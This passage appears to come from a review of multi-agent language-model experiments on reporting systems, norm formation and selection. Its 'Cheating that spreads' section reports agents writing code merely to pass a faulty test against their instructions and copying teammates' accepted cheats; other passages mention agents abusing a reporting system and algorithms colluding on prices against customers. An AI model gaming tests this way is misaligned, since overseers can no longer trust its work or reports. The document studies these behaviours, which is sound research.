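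Ye and Steinhardt then tried ways to limit the abuse. The most reliable one gave each agent a reputation as a reporter,

*ρ* = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is its number of confirmed reports, *f* its number of false ones and *k* the severity of the penalty. A new agent starts at 0.67. If *k* is 3, its reputation drops to 0.33 after one false report and 0.17 after two. The system investigates an accusation only when the reputations of the accusers add up to at least 0.67, so a discredited agent can't trigger an investigation alone.

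This method came first or second in 11 of 12 tests. A harsher rule, which removed any agent whose report failed a check, worked better against agents explicitly told to abuse the system. But it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake, and in one chatbot test it did worse than removing agents at random.

### Is it a norm?

Agents that all contribute the same amount may be following a shared norm, copying each other or each doing what they would have done alone. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking agents what they expected. Twelve agents played a common-fund game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each agent had 10 units a round, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each group member. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially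 acceptable.

Merely asking these questions raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 units in the four small models tested, which included GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3.1-8B. The agents' answers became part of their later prompts, so the questions worked partly as instructions. Agents agreed more over time, but more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable.

Some versions of the experiments let agents hold group discussions or choose partners based on past behaviour. Partner choice steered groups away from poor contributors but did little to make those agents contribute more. Discussion had a much larger effect on their contributions. Groups could therefore have reached similar levels of contribution in different ways, only some of which involve partner choice, which matters so much in animals.

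*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that do not depend on what agents say. First, behaviour in the group should become more uniform. Second, this uniformity should depend on how agents reward or punish each other, or have depended on it earlier in the same group. Third, repeated runs under similar conditions should settle on different behaviours, as countries have settled on driving on different sides of the road.

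The equal shares in the disaster game would probably fail the second test, because models kept contributing something even alongside scripted players who always gave nothing and never reacted. Anagnou and Salge allow for such behaviour, which human societies may have maintained and a model then learned from its training data. It can look like a norm even though nothing in the group of agents maintains it.

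### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

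When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team version, 4 of 68 cheated.

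When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

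Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. The labels must matter, since agents copied an accepted cheat far more often than the same cheat marked as rejected. But agents can learn how to pass a test that honest code fails even from a rejected cheat.

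Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. No submission carried a label, and each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

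Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Honest agents can therefore provide weak enforcement if the system has not already approved the offence.

All of this happened without selection, because the models' weights (the numbers set by training) stayed fixed and no agent survived or reproduced at another's expense. People break rules more readily when they see others do so, and the models may have learned this from human text. The instructions also contributed, as the sentence about acceptance shows. Vaid gives good reason to test agents in groups as well as alone, but not to conclude that competition between agents made them dishonest.

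### What a test of selection would need

Several experiments involve selection, but most select among behaviours the researchers wrote into the prompt. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, simulated a society of hunter-gatherers and told each agent either to be selfish, to care only for kin, to help those who reciprocate or to help everyone. Offspring inherited their parents' type. Across 20 runs, the reciprocal and universal helpers survived most reliably, and the selfish agents did badly. Large prey were easier to hunt in groups, so the simulation rewarded cooperation from the start. The experiment shows which instructed dispositions do well in such a world, but not that those dispositions would arise there without instruction.

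*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) provides a better model for such a test, although it studied arithmetic and not cooperation. Its twenty agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with different prompts, and none of them knew how the market worked. Agents with rewritten copies of profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When they paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because shorter answers saved money but were less accurate. Selection can therefore produce a trait that nobody rewarded, in this case inaccuracy.

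In a version where survival was random, accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the rise under selection. Without this comparison, it would be easy to mistake an effect of the rewriting for an effect of selection, which is the problem with the donor game.

| Experiment | Selection or training | What the researchers supplied |
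|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Richest half survive and pass on strategies | The goal of maximising one's own resources |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | High-scoring attitudes spread | Aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes |
| Willis and colleagues | Users copy higher earners | Collective and selfish attitudes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Survivors pass on their moral type | Four moral types |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Profitable prompts spread | A first prompt with no market rules |
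| Huynh and colleagues | Calculated afterwards from payoffs | The target and hints at an equal split |
| Gupta and colleagues | Agents learn from successful peers | Punishment and voting |
| Zhu and colleagues | None | A selfish goal and a gossip system |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Partner choice, but no reproduction | Different tendencies to cooperate, and questions about norms |
| Ye and Steinhardt | Removal of agents; some trained beforehand on unrelated data | Norms and a reporting system |
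| Vaid | None | A rule against cheating |

None of these experiments trained a language model's weights through play in a group, but such training can produce enforcement in simpler programs. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms had no human text to imitate and no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to cooperate with each other at their customers' expense, keeping prices high and punishing price cuts with temporary price wars.

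A proper test with language models would compare a model's behavior before and after group training, using an unfamiliar game and prompts that do not mention fairness or norms. Researchers would train some copies on the success of their group, some on their individual scores and some with rewards unrelated to cooperation. If a trait appears only in the copies trained for group success, and persists when the wording and the task change, selection is the best explanation.

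To find out whether scale matters, researchers would also have to vary, one at a time, the number of agents, how much they share rewards and how likely they are to meet again. Once a trait has appeared, researchers could test whether cooperation depends on it by blocking punishment or hiding reputations. Loyalty to the group needs a separate test, because none of these experiments were designed to show whether agents that have learned to cooperate treat well-behaved outsiders, including people, worse than members of their own group.
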